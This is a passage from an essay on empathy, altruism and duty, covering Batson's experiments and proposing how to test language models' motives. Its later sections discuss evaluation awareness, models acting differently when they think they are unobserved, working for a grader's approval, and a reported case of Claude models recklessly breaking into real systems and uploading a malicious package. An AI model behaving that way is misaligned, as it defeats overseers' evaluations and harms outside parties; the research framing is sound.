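People who reported more empathic concern volunteered more hours, and secrecy did not significantly change that relationship. Their personal distress did not predict how many hours they offered. How strongly they endorsed a "principle of care", the view that one ought to help those in need, also predicted their hours. Each extra point of endorsement multiplied the expected hours by about 2.6 when the choice was secret, but by only about 1.1 when it was public.

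The opposite was true of people who said they like their moral character to show in what they do, a trait that predicted more help in public than in secret. Together, the two results suggest that people who care about appearances are more likely to help when others will know, and that those who help in secret are mostly people who think they ought to. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers examined several traits, so one of these patterns could be due to chance. Still, the results are a rare sign of a duty motive in an experiment designed to study empathy.

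Only the original experiment supports the claim that *raising* empathy increases secret helping, and the replication neither confirmed nor refuted it. Both the 1986 work and the replication support the weaker claim that people who feel more empathy help more even in secret. This suggests that fear of other people's blame is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish altruism, because people who feel more empathy may also feel more bound by a principle. The evidence that empathy increases helping in general is stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the large online experiment that McAuliffe, McCullough and others published in 2018 clearly supported that link, but it did not settle what motivated people to help.

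The replication also suggests that people offer less help when they doubt the cover story. At the end of each session, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions to find out whether the participant had seen through it. The most suspicious participants had offered about 37% fewer hours, though this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Someone who doubts that Janet exists has little reason to offer to befriend her.

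### Judging oneself

A sealed envelope hides a refusal from other people, but the woman who refuses still knows about it and may feel guilty. In 1988 Batson's group tried to remove the motive of avoiding guilt by giving people an excuse not to help. In one experiment, participants could pledge time to a young woman in need on a form that showed how seven earlier students had responded. On some forms five of the seven had pledged, and on others only two had, which made it easier to feel justified in refusing. The excuse reduced helping only among people with low empathy.

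In another experiment, participants could offer to take another student's electric shocks, but they had to pass a test first. If the researchers said that most students failed it, someone who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. When the pass mark was hard to reach, people with low empathy did worse than when it was easy, while people with high empathy did better, as we would expect if they wanted to end the other student's suffering.

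People also create their own excuses by avoiding information about how their choices affect others. Yamamoto and Hashimoto describe a dictator game by Dana and colleagues in which the dictator could take $5 and leave the recipient $5, or take $6 and leave the recipient $1. When dictators could see both amounts, 26% took the $6. That rose to 63% when the recipient's amount was hidden unless the dictator pressed a button, and only 56% pressed it. Someone who wanted the recipient to do well would have looked, so some of the generosity in the ordinary game seems to come from a reluctance to be knowingly selfish.

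Yamamoto and Hashimoto ran a similar game with 200 Japanese adults and told half of them that the recipient had just lost ¥400 of the ¥500 earned in an earlier task. About 60% of each group declined to look at the recipient's payoff. But news of the loss did not increase reported empathy, so the experiment can't show whether empathic people would look.

### An observer who sees everything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection that applies even when an envelope hides a participant's choice from other people. Many people believe in a God who knows what they do and think, and who may punish them for it in this life or afterwards. If a participant with this belief also thinks God is more likely to punish a refusal when she feels empathy for the person in need, she has a selfish reason to help Janet in secret. The same belief would explain why people with high empathy stay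 to help Elaine when leaving is easy.

The second assumption is essential because if God punished all refusals equally, fear of God would increase helping at every level of empathy and couldn't explain why people with high empathy helped more. No direct evidence supports the assumption, but it isn't far-fetched, since a believer might well think it worse to ignore a need that has moved her. Researchers could test it by comparing believers with people who are confident that no such God exists. If divine punishment explains the results, empathy should not increase secret helping among the unbelievers. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has systematically ruled out this explanation, which is enough to undermine an argument for altruism that depends on having eliminated every egoistic alternative.

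A language model could be in much the same position as the believer. During reinforcement learning, a grader scored its answers, and in an ordinary conversation the model can't be certain that nobody will score this one. It may therefore treat any exchange as one that could be graded, whatever a researcher tells it about privacy. It might do so because it represents a possible grader, or because behavior that earned high scores has become a habit. Unlike religious belief, a model's suspicion that it is being tested varies from one prompt to the next, and researchers can try to measure it.

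### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The most direct way to measure it is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did this in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They used 20 questions, four of them from an earlier study by Needham and colleagues. Some of the questions don't mention testing, such as whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer would look like. For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions that worked best in a trial, then scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

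They summarise the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make the model suspect a test, and the model may not answer honestly. AUROC partly corrects for the first problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if suspicion rises equally for all transcripts. Writing style also affects the scores. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts.

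"Being tested" covers more than one belief. On some benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost always recognised where the transcripts came from, but when asked about motivation, it almost always answered that the purpose was to get a practical task done. A model in that state could recognise a test and still treat the work as worth doing.

Researchers can instead look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which show how misleading this can be:

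| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

When asked, the newer model recognised tests more than three times as often as the older one, even though its reasoning alone suggested that it was less aware of being tested.

A third approach is to look inside the network. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of activations that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the models rarely mentioned a test, and these mentions were only weakly correlated with how strongly a prompt activated the pattern. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a pattern chosen at random.

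It is hard to say which measure is right without knowing what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, and to stop mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in nearly every answer to two standard sets of exam questions. They tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with ten linear probes and two newer families of methods. None predicted it reliably, even though the model was relying on conspicuous clues.

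The trained model seldom produced the sign on tests of harmful or unethical conduct, which look less like exams. A researcher therefore can't tell from a model's ability to spot a quiz whether it will also spot a staged moral choice. The original Qwen3.5-27B also voiced suspicion of being evaluated on 9.5% of prompts taken from real users, compared with 14% on a standard set of harmful requests. Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot themselves. Even so, a model's conduct with the public doesn't reliably show what it does when it doesn't suspect it is being observed.

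### Recognising a test and acting on it

Some models have behaved differently when researchers told them they were unobserved. But models that recognise a test do not always act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percent between the two situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

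These averages are reassuring about many models, but we can infer little from them about any particular one. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Nobody could rule out that the model was putting on an act, and that was reason enough to decline without proof.

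Conversely, a model can mistake a real situation for a test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real external systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

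These incidents make it harder to infer motive from behaviour. Shooting people in a video game does not show indifference to human life, and neither does a break-in by a model that really believes no one can get hurt. But an agent who cares about others should check when there are signs that the people are real. The dictators who did not press the button avoided finding out whom their choice would hurt. The models' disregard for evidence that the people were real therefore reveals more about their motives than the break-ins do, though eagerness to finish the task would explain it just as well as a lack of concern.

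### What a difference shows

Suppose a model works harder for a user when it thinks someone will grade the conversation. It may want the grade. But a model that believes it is in a test usually also believes that the user is invented, and this second belief matters to a model that cares about users, because an invented user has no welfare to protect. A study that simply compares "test" with "real use" changes both beliefs at once. The researcher needs to vary them separately:

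| What the model is after | Real user, graded | Real user, not graded | Invented user, graded | Invented user, not graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its grader's approval | Full effort | Less effort | Full effort | Less effort |
| The user's welfare | Full effort | Full effort | Less effort | Less effort |
| Obedience to a rule to do every job well | Full effort | Full effort | Full effort | Full effort |
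| Nothing; it helps out of habit | Full effort | Full effort | Full effort | Full effort |

Comparing the first two columns corresponds to Fultz's envelopes. The user is real in both, so if effort drops when the grading is removed, the model was working at least partly for the grade. Comparing the first and third columns tests whether the model's effort depends on somebody benefiting. If effort is lower in the third, that is evidence of concern for users, unless the model has inferred that its grader gives less weight to how it treats invented people.

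Besides removing the grader, telling a model that nobody is watching may suggest that the user wants rules broken or that a test of its honesty has begun, since people rarely say such a thing unless they have something to hide. A model that then behaves worse might be following what it takes to be a hint. Researchers can check for this by including harmless tasks with no rule to break. If the model becomes careless with those too, the missing grade is a more likely explanation than a hint.

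When behaviour is the same in both conditions, the result often supports no conclusion. The model may not have noticed or believed the story. It may have helped as much as it could in both cases, so no difference could appear. Or it may treat every conversation as graded, including those in the secret condition. Fultz and colleagues could draw a conclusion from the lack of a difference because it was reasonable to think that students trusted a sealed envelope, and because empathy had changed the offers, which showed that they could vary.

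A null result from a model is likewise informative only with evidence that the model's belief changed, and no single measure provides that evidence. Asking the model whether it suspects a test may create the suspicion, a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one, and readings of its internal states are unreliable. Researchers can partly solve this problem by running the same test on a copy of the model deliberately trained to please its grader, much as Højmark and colleagues did to check their own method. If that copy works less when the cover story implies that the grader is absent, the story can reveal the motive in at least one model. It then has a fair chance of revealing the same motive in the original, though a model that is better at recognising tests could still disbelieve the story.

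## Setting motives against each other

Keeping the choice about Janet secret could not show whether women helped her out of concern or on principle, because either motive would lead them to befriend her. Kant's philanthropist could likewise have given out of either sympathy or duty. To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which concern for someone would lead to one act and duty to another.

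Loewenstein and Small, in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, repeat an example from Batson's group. An employer who values fairness can promote only one of two people. The first is better qualified and more deserving, but the second has just lost her mother. Fairness favours the first candidate, but compassion favours the second, so the employer's choice shows which motive was stronger, provided the candidates don't differ in any other relevant way.

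Huckleberry Finn, whose case the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in 1974, also faces a conflict between motives. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but feels too much sympathy for Jim to do it. Duty can't explain Huck's choice, because he thinks he is doing wrong. A test of this kind therefore depends on what the person believes duty requires, even if that belief is as badly mistaken as Huck's.

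### Moving Sheri Summers up the list

Batson et al. (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, set compassion against fairness in two experiments. In the first, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. The researchers led some of them to feel empathy for one worker, Participant C, who was in need. Those who felt empathy were significantly more likely to favour C than the others, who tended to assign the tasks fairly.

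In the second experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a "very brave, bright 10-year-old" with a painful terminal illness. She was on the waiting list of the Quality Life Foundation, a charity that helped dying children. The participants didn't know she was fictional. According to HotAir's *Why empathy is bad* (2016), which quotes an account by the psychologist Paul Bloom, half of them had to stay objective and try not to get caught up in Sheri's feelings. The other half had to imagine how she felt and try to feel the full impact of what she had been through.

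The researchers then offered to move Sheri up the list. Children with higher priority, who were also terminally ill, would have to wait longer as a result.

| Instruction before the interview | Participants who moved Sheri up |
|---|---|
| Stay objective | About one-third |
| Imagine how Sheri feels | About three-quarters |

The gap of roughly 42 percentage points bears on the question that Janet's letters left open, whether empathy increases helping by making people feel more bound by a principle. If it did, the participants who imagined Sheri's feelings should have been at least as careful about fairness as the others. Following a principle of helping those in greatest need would have meant leaving the list alone, but most of them changed it. Batson et al. conclude that altruism and the desire to uphold justice are independent motives, which don't always favour the same act.

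The experiment is stronger evidence against fairness as the motive than for altruism. The interview was probably upsetting, and participants could have moved Sheri up to relieve their own distress, without hearing from the children who would wait longer. The Elaine experiments make that explanation less likely, but they involved different people in a different situation, and Cialdini's group objected to this method of ruling out selfish motives one at a time.

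Another problem is that telling people to take "an objective perspective" comes close to telling them to be impartial, so some of the detached group may have kept the list in order because they thought the experimenter wanted it. The study also had no group without instructions. Since staying objective lowers empathy and imagining someone's feelings barely raises it, most people who heard the interview without instructions would probably have favoured Sheri too. The difference between the groups may therefore be due more to detachment making people fairer than to empathy making them partial.

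Batson and colleagues describe related experiments in which participants divided scarce resources within a group. Participants who felt empathy for one member gave that member more, which left the group as a whole worse off. When others could see the decision, empathy could harm the common good more than selfishness did. Batson and colleagues explain that people disapprove of selfishness but not of compassion, so an audience would restrain participants from taking too much for themselves but not from giving too much to someone they felt empathy for.

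Klimecki and colleagues also argue that people in their own study who gave away over 70% of their money after watching videos of suffering had overcome the fairness norm of an equal split. This evidence is weaker, because many people would think it fair to give an orphan more than half.

### Partiality as a principle

Someone who moved Sheri up might have been acting on a principle. Most people think they have a duty to do more for their own children than for other people's. Even Bloom, who uses the Sheri experiment to argue that empathy is a poor moral guide, accepts some partiality. According to Prospect's *Against Empathy*, a review of his book, he doesn't see why parents who could afford a good private school would send their child to a bad state one. If partiality can be a duty, the experiment may have set one duty against another.

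The best answer comes from the first experiment. Participants who had favoured C agreed with everyone else that partiality was less fair and less moral. People who act on a principle normally think it makes their act right, but these participants were more like Huck. Their judgement is hard to reconcile with a principle of partiality, although they may only have given the answer they thought respectable, and the evidence concerns C, not Sheri.

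Sheri was also a stranger, and duties of partiality usually come from a relationship, such as being someone's parent or friend. The two groups differed only in a few sentences of instructions, so the principle could explain the gap only if it required people to favour whoever they had just been imagining. A broader principle, such as following one's compassion, would fit the behaviour better. The experiment can't rule it out, though the participants' own judgement of partiality counts against it.

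Another difficulty is that concern need not be partial. Peterson (2017), in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, argues that Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz treat empathy as a fixed trait, when people can learn to feel it more appropriately. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy spontaneously favours people nearby and can't take in large numbers of people. But they point out that people can choose whose feelings to imagine, so reason can partly correct the bias. Law et al. (2026) report that people who donate organs to strangers show heightened empathy even for people psychologically distant from them.

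A participant who had also imagined the children ahead of Sheri might have left the list alone out of concern for them. So moving Sheri up is evidence against fairness as the motive, but keeping the order is weaker evidence for it. The conflict can distinguish fairness from concern for one person, but not necessarily from concern for everyone on the list.

### The coin in the sealed room

People who act fairly may only want to look fair. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) distinguishes moral integrity, whose goal is to be moral, from moral hypocrisy, whose goal is to appear moral without giving anything up, if possible. Moral integrity is a duty motive and hypocrisy is an egoistic one. To tell them apart, an experimenter can set fairness against self-interest and offer people a way to look fair without being fair.

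*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) set motives against each other in three small studies with 80 women students. Each student assigned one of two tasks to herself and the other to another participant. According to *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015), the better task could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was boring and earned nothing. The student chose alone behind a closed door. She would never meet the other participant, who would not know that anyone had chosen.

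In Study 1, the researchers did not mention morality. Of 20 women, 16 took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In Study 2, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair method and left the decision to the participant. Ten of the 20 flipped, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. If they had all obeyed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine winning would be:

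chance of ten wins = 1/1024

chance of exactly nine wins = 10/1024

chance of nine or more = 11/1024 ≈ 1.1%

Some of the women almost certainly ignored the coin, because a fair coin would have given the better task to only about five of them. This suggests that about four of the five who lost the flip took the better task anyway. Sie reports that 90% of those who didn't flip also took it, so flipping didn't improve the other participant's chances of getting the better task. But it did improve the women's opinion of themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who took the better task after flipping rated the morality of their decision at 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

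In Study 3, the women could also be fair by accepting an assignment the experimenter had made. They were significantly more likely to accept it when it gave them the better task.

Later versions tested how people deceived themselves. They may have flipped the coin without deciding which side meant what, so the researchers labelled the sides, but the results stayed the same. The researchers also secretly observed the room and found that people who flipped and disregarded the result still rated themselves higher (5.56) than people who took the better task without flipping (3.89). When participants learned that the other person would hear how they had decided, 80% used the coin, but they still took the better task just as often.

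A mirror on the wall, which makes people more aware of themselves, had more effect. With it in place, the coin's results were no longer suspiciously favourable. But the effect was weaker if the researchers had not stated beforehand that an equal chance was fair, and some participants then said that taking the better task was the moral choice. Batson's group concluded that people who could no longer avoid comparing their conduct with a standard changed the standard to fit their conduct.

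### Hope, hypocrisy and a real obligation

On Batson's account, people flip the coin intending to disregard a bad result. On a later reading, they flip hoping to win the better task with a clear conscience, and look for a reason to take it anyway only if they lose. Making the result binding could help distinguish these accounts, because someone who plans to cheat would have little reason to flip, while someone who hopes to win may still do so.

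The later reading is kinder to the participants because it doesn't imply that they planned to cheat, but it still doesn't give them a duty motive. Wanting to win without self-reproach is egoistic, and most of those who lost were unwilling to give up the raffle ticket to be fair. Some may have truly wanted to be fair, but wanted the raffle ticket more. A real motive can be outweighed by a stronger one, as with the strong shocks in Batson's 1983 study.

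Sie doubts that taking the better task is wrong. Suppose two people kneel to pick up a stranger's groceries and see an expensive bracelet at the same moment. They have equal claims to it, and grabbing it would be rude. But a person who gets there first and finds it alone doesn't owe a share to someone who arrives a moment later. The participant behind the closed door may be more like the first to arrive, and may think of fairness only because the experimenter brings it up.

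This is a good objection to treating Study 1 as evidence of bad character. A low rating for morality may mean only that a woman thought she could have done better, not that she had broken a rule she accepted. The objection is less convincing for Study 2, because someone who flips a coin to settle a matter has accepted that the other person might win, and having been in the room first is not a good enough excuse for ignoring the result.

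The studies were small, and Batson's conclusion that there is little evidence of moral integrity goes somewhat beyond what they show. Four of the women in Study 1 gave the better task away, and nobody knows whether they did it from duty, concern or a wish to think well of themselves.

Compassion could move people in this dilemma more than a reminder of fairness did. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested the Golden Rule by asking participants to imagine themselves in the other person's place before assigning the tasks. This did little to make them more generous. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* reports that imagining the other person's feelings, however, increased both empathy and the number who gave the better task away. Empathy had made people unfair to the children ahead of Sheri, but it made them less selfish here because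 they felt it for the person they were tempted to cheat.

### A waiting list for a language model

A researcher could ask a model to manage the waiting list of a charity that pays for children's home nursing. All the children on the list need it equally, and the charity helps them in the order they applied. The researcher then changes one child's case in one of two ways. In one version, the file of a boy called Marek, who is low on the list, includes a vivid account of his nights in pain, though his need is no greater than anyone else's. In the other, a child at the same position has a much greater need, but the file gives only a medical score.

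| What the model is after | No differences between the children | Vivid story, same need | Greater need, no story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The welfare of the child it has read about | Keeps the order | Moves Marek up | Keeps the order |
| The welfare of all the children | Keeps the order | Keeps the order | Moves the neediest child up |
| Obedience to the charity's rule | Keeps the order | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
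| Its grader's approval | Does what the grader rewards | Does what the grader rewards | Does what the grader rewards |

The last column separates concern for everyone from obedience to the rule, which Sheri's list could not do. The column still can't separate that concern from a principle of helping the neediest first. To tell whether the model is seeking the grader's reward, the researcher would again need copies of the model with opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

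A vivid story also contains information, so the model might infer from Marek's bad nights that his medical score is out of date. Research on people suggests a way to avoid this. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit than when it had yet to choose one from a list, although they learned nothing personal about the family in either case. Prospect describes a similar experiment in which participants could share $10 with a person known only by a number. Participants who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave 60% more than those who drew it afterwards.

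The researcher could do the same with the model by telling it either that the next place will go to child 17 or that it will go to a child yet to be drawn. If the model does more for child 17, extra information about the child can't be the reason. The researcher could also include a long file of irrelevant detail as a control, because the model might favour Marek simply for having the longest entry.

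### How models divide scarce goods

Recent studies of how models allocate resources have tested other conflicts, especially between equality and blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 language model configurations who should get a kidney. The models could choose Patient A, who had never engaged in harmful behaviour, choose Patient B, or leave it to chance. Models that reason before answering chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%, both far less often than people did.

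The models clearly distinguished degrees of responsibility when asked to rate them, so they had not overlooked blame. In most cases where a reasoning model rated a patient highly responsible but still chose at random, its written reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment. This looks like a principle outweighing blame. However, written reasoning can leave out what drove a choice, and choosing at random is also the answer least likely to draw criticism. Because the study set the principle against blame, it provides little evidence about whether compassion would have outweighed the principle.

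In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models set priorities among requests for aid. When they divided money, they gave less to people who had caused their own need than to people whose need had structural causes. The median gap across models was $165 with the basic wording, $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and $381 when it asked who was most deserving. One would expect asking who is most deserving to widen the gap, but it is odd that asking who would benefit most did too, because that question isn't about blame. Since a few words can change an allocation this much, a researcher should not take one answer as evidence of a settled principle.

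In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), limiting how much models could write while they allocated resources made the allocations consistently less fair but produced a higher return. Models could therefore balance fairness and welfare differently in a waiting-list test that asks for a single word than in one that asks for an explanation, so the researcher should try both.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to victims as people do. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated the moral character of victims higher than that of non-victims. On a nine-point scale, the difference ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, which was close to the human figure, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a model that rates Marek's character higher won't necessarily move him up a list, and models' choices differ from their stated values often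 enough to need separate treatment.

### A coin for a language model

To repeat the coin study with a language model, a researcher has to give the model something to gain. Suppose the model shares a programming job with another AI agent and decides who does which half. One half has clear tests that are easy to pass, and the other is a tedious clean-up that graders tend to mark down. The researcher includes in the model's instructions that most people consider a random draw fair.

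The draw has to come from an outside program that returns heads or tails and records the result. A model that "flips a coin" in its own text only writes a word, and it might write "heads" more often because people do. With an outside record, the researcher knows every result without having to spy on anyone, and can calculate the rate that Batson's group could only estimate in Study 2:

rate of ignoring the draw = losing draws after which the model takes the better half ÷ all losing draws

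The researcher should also count how often the model draws again after losing, or tells the other agent that it won. In some runs, the two halves should be equally attractive. If the model ignores the draw just as often in those runs, it is being careless rather than selfish. Comparing copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about which half the grader marks generously would show whether the model is after the score.

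*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related comparison, in which a model divides goods either as a bystander or as one of the recipients. If the division shifts in the model's favour when it becomes a recipient, that could be a sign of self-interest, or the model may just be doing what it expects a person in that role to do. The researchers also changed the order in which they listed the goods and people, a precaution that both the waiting list and the coin test need.

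A capable model might obey nearly every draw because it wants to be fair, because it has learned to act on whatever its tools return, or because it expects someone to check the record. Making the record seem private would help rule out the last reason. But Batson's experiments are well known, and a model trained on accounts of them may recognise the coin and give the answer that makes it look good, which is moral hypocrisy.

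### When developers ask for both care and rules

These tests assume that a model's choice in a conflict reveals which motive is stronger. That assumption is doubtful because developers ask models both to care about people and to follow rules, as Anthropic does in its 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A model might keep the waiting list in order because training rewarded respect for fair procedures in similar cases, or move Marek up because training rewarded compassion, whatever goal the model has.

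A motive that comes from training can still be genuine. But if a developer has trained a model on many conflicts much like the one in the test, we learn little about the model's motive from its choice. In the same way, we would learn little about a child's reasons for dividing sweets fairly in an experiment if the child had practised it many times in front of a teacher.

A model may also hold a rule with built-in exceptions, such as keeping the order unless a child is rapidly getting worse. It will then move such a child up, just as a model that cares about the child would. To tell the two models apart, the researcher can look for needs that nobody would have listed in advance. Marek's twin sister might already be receiving help in another town, and both children might be miserable at being apart. The rule's exceptions probably wouldn't cover this, but a model that cared about Marek should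 see that it matters. If the rule instead allows an exception whenever keeping the order would be cruel, it covers everything a caring model would notice, and the researcher can't tell the two models apart by their choices about the list.

Researchers can still test whether a model is deferring to its developer. They could follow Højmark and colleagues and train one copy on invented documents in which the developer values mercy above procedure, and another on documents that say the reverse. If the first copy moves Marek up and the second leaves him where he is, both are probably doing what they think the developer wants, even if one explains its choice as kindness and the other as fairness. If both make the same choice, deference becomes less likely, provided the documents changed what the copies believe about the developer. A habit from earlier training could still explain the choice.

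## Asking about moral values

A questionnaire about moral values is much easier to run than an experiment that sets motives against each other, which needs careful staging and tests only one kind of choice. Batson distrusted people's answers about why they helped, but researchers use these questionnaires to ask what matters in general when deciding whether something is right or wrong. They can then check whether people who give more weight to suffering also help more. Researchers now put the same questions to language models.

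Most of this work uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people are born with several kinds of moral intuition, which cultures develop to different degrees. The original five are care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers physical disgust and ideas of sanctity. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three hold groups together. In American surveys, liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, and conservatives give all five about equal weight.

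### From answers to a score

Researchers use three main instruments:

| Instrument | Length | What the respondent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) | 30 items in two parts | How relevant 15 considerations are to right and wrong, then agreement with 15 moral statements |
| Its revision, the MFQ-2 | 36 items | How well each statement describes the respondent |
| Moral foundations vignettes | About 100 short scenes | How wrong it is for someone else to act in a certain way |

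The MFQ-2 has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality, the view that everyone should get the same, and proportionality, the view that people should get what they have earned. In each vignette, respondents imagine witnessing an offence against a single foundation. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), which turns the vignettes into pictures, describes three kinds of offence against care: emotional harm to people, physical harm to people and physical harm to animals.

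Each foundation in the MFQ has six items, three in each part. Here is how an imaginary respondent might answer the care items, which I have shortened, on the usual scale from 0 to 5:

| Care item | Rating |
|---|---|
| Relevant: whether someone suffered emotionally | 5 |
| Relevant: whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person | 4 |
| Relevant: whether someone was cruel | 5 |
| Agree: compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue | 4 |
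| Agree: hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do | 3 |
| Agree: it can never be right to kill a human being | 3 |

care score = (5 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4.0

This score means little without others to compare it with, because most people give care a lot of weight. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses the answers of 1,282 Norwegian adults as a baseline. Their loyalty, authority and purity scores were roughly one point per item lower than their care and fairness scores.

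### Caring and approving of care

A high care score means that a person thinks suffering and cruelty matter a great deal to right and wrong, not that concern for others motivates them. Only one of the six items mentions looking after anyone, and it is about how to judge such an act, not whether the respondent would do it. The item about killing is just a rule. Someone could agree with all six on principle and feel little concern for other people.

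The mix of motives is easier to see in the MFQ-2. Respondents say in one care item whether everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard, in another whether they feel empathy for people who have suffered, and in a third whether it pains them to see someone ignore another person's needs. These items come close to duty, empathic concern and personal distress, which Batson's experiments try to separate, but the care score averages them. Kant's philanthropist, who no longer feels sympathy because of his own grief, could still agree strongly with the first item.

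Even a perfect measure of someone's values would not reveal the motive for a particular act. The student at the nursing home may sincerely value care and still have gone last Saturday to improve her résumé.

### Do the scores predict helping?

The scores could still be useful if they predicted who helps, but there is less evidence on this in people than there is on politics. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) cites 2016 work by Nilsson and colleagues as showing that people's moral foundations affect their donations. A correlation between care scores and donations would be equally consistent with concern for others, duty and a wish to live up to one's self-image. McCauley and colleagues' finding that endorsing a "principle of care" predicted secret helping is more relevant to motives, because that scale concerns what people think they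 ought to do.

Critics also doubt that the foundations fit together as the theory predicts, with care and fairness in one cluster and the other three in another. The Norwegian answers do show this pattern. Care and fairness scores correlate at 0.61, and the other three correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations between the two groups range from 0.08 to 0.37. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Atari and colleagues in which the relationships varied considerably between societies, and the foundations often formed one connected network instead of two clusters.

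*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) describes two further criticisms of the original questionnaire, that it suits Western, educated and rich populations best and that its idea of fairness is too simple. Atari and colleagues designed the MFQ-2 to fix both problems and tested it in 25 populations. These criticisms matter less for one person's care score than for comparisons between cultures, which assume that everyone understands the items the same way.

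### Models' answers

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models, ten times each. The models averaged 4.11 for care and 4.41 for fairness, but about 2.5 each for loyalty and authority and 1.95 for purity. Their care scores ranged from 2.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.00 for GPT-4o Mini.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored exactly 2.00 for loyalty and authority, and on this scale a 2 means "slightly relevant" in the first part and "slightly disagree" in the second. Such uniform answers look more like reluctance to take a moral position than a considered view that cruelty hardly matters, so they are too little to conclude that the model cares less about suffering. Both low and high scores can reflect how a model handles questions about itself.

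In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 concrete vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one vignette about care, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged offences against care and fairness more harshly and offences against loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. For most companies, the larger and more capable models differed more from the human sample than the company's other models did.

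Kirgis also found that models that were harsh about care tended to be harsh about purity and authority too. They were not especially harsh about fairness, though the theory predicts they would be. Kirgis suspects that this is because all developers try hard to prevent toxic output. If so, a severe rating for the boy on the subway may come from training against offensive content and reveal little about concern for the amputee.

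The ratings are at least fairly stable. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave six models 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Stable ratings are reliable, but they can still be uninformative.

### Changing the language or the character

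Aksoy tested four models with official translations of the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times in each. All four scored higher for care, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the first group of languages than in the second:

| Model | English, French, Spanish and Russian | Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.70 | 4.07 |
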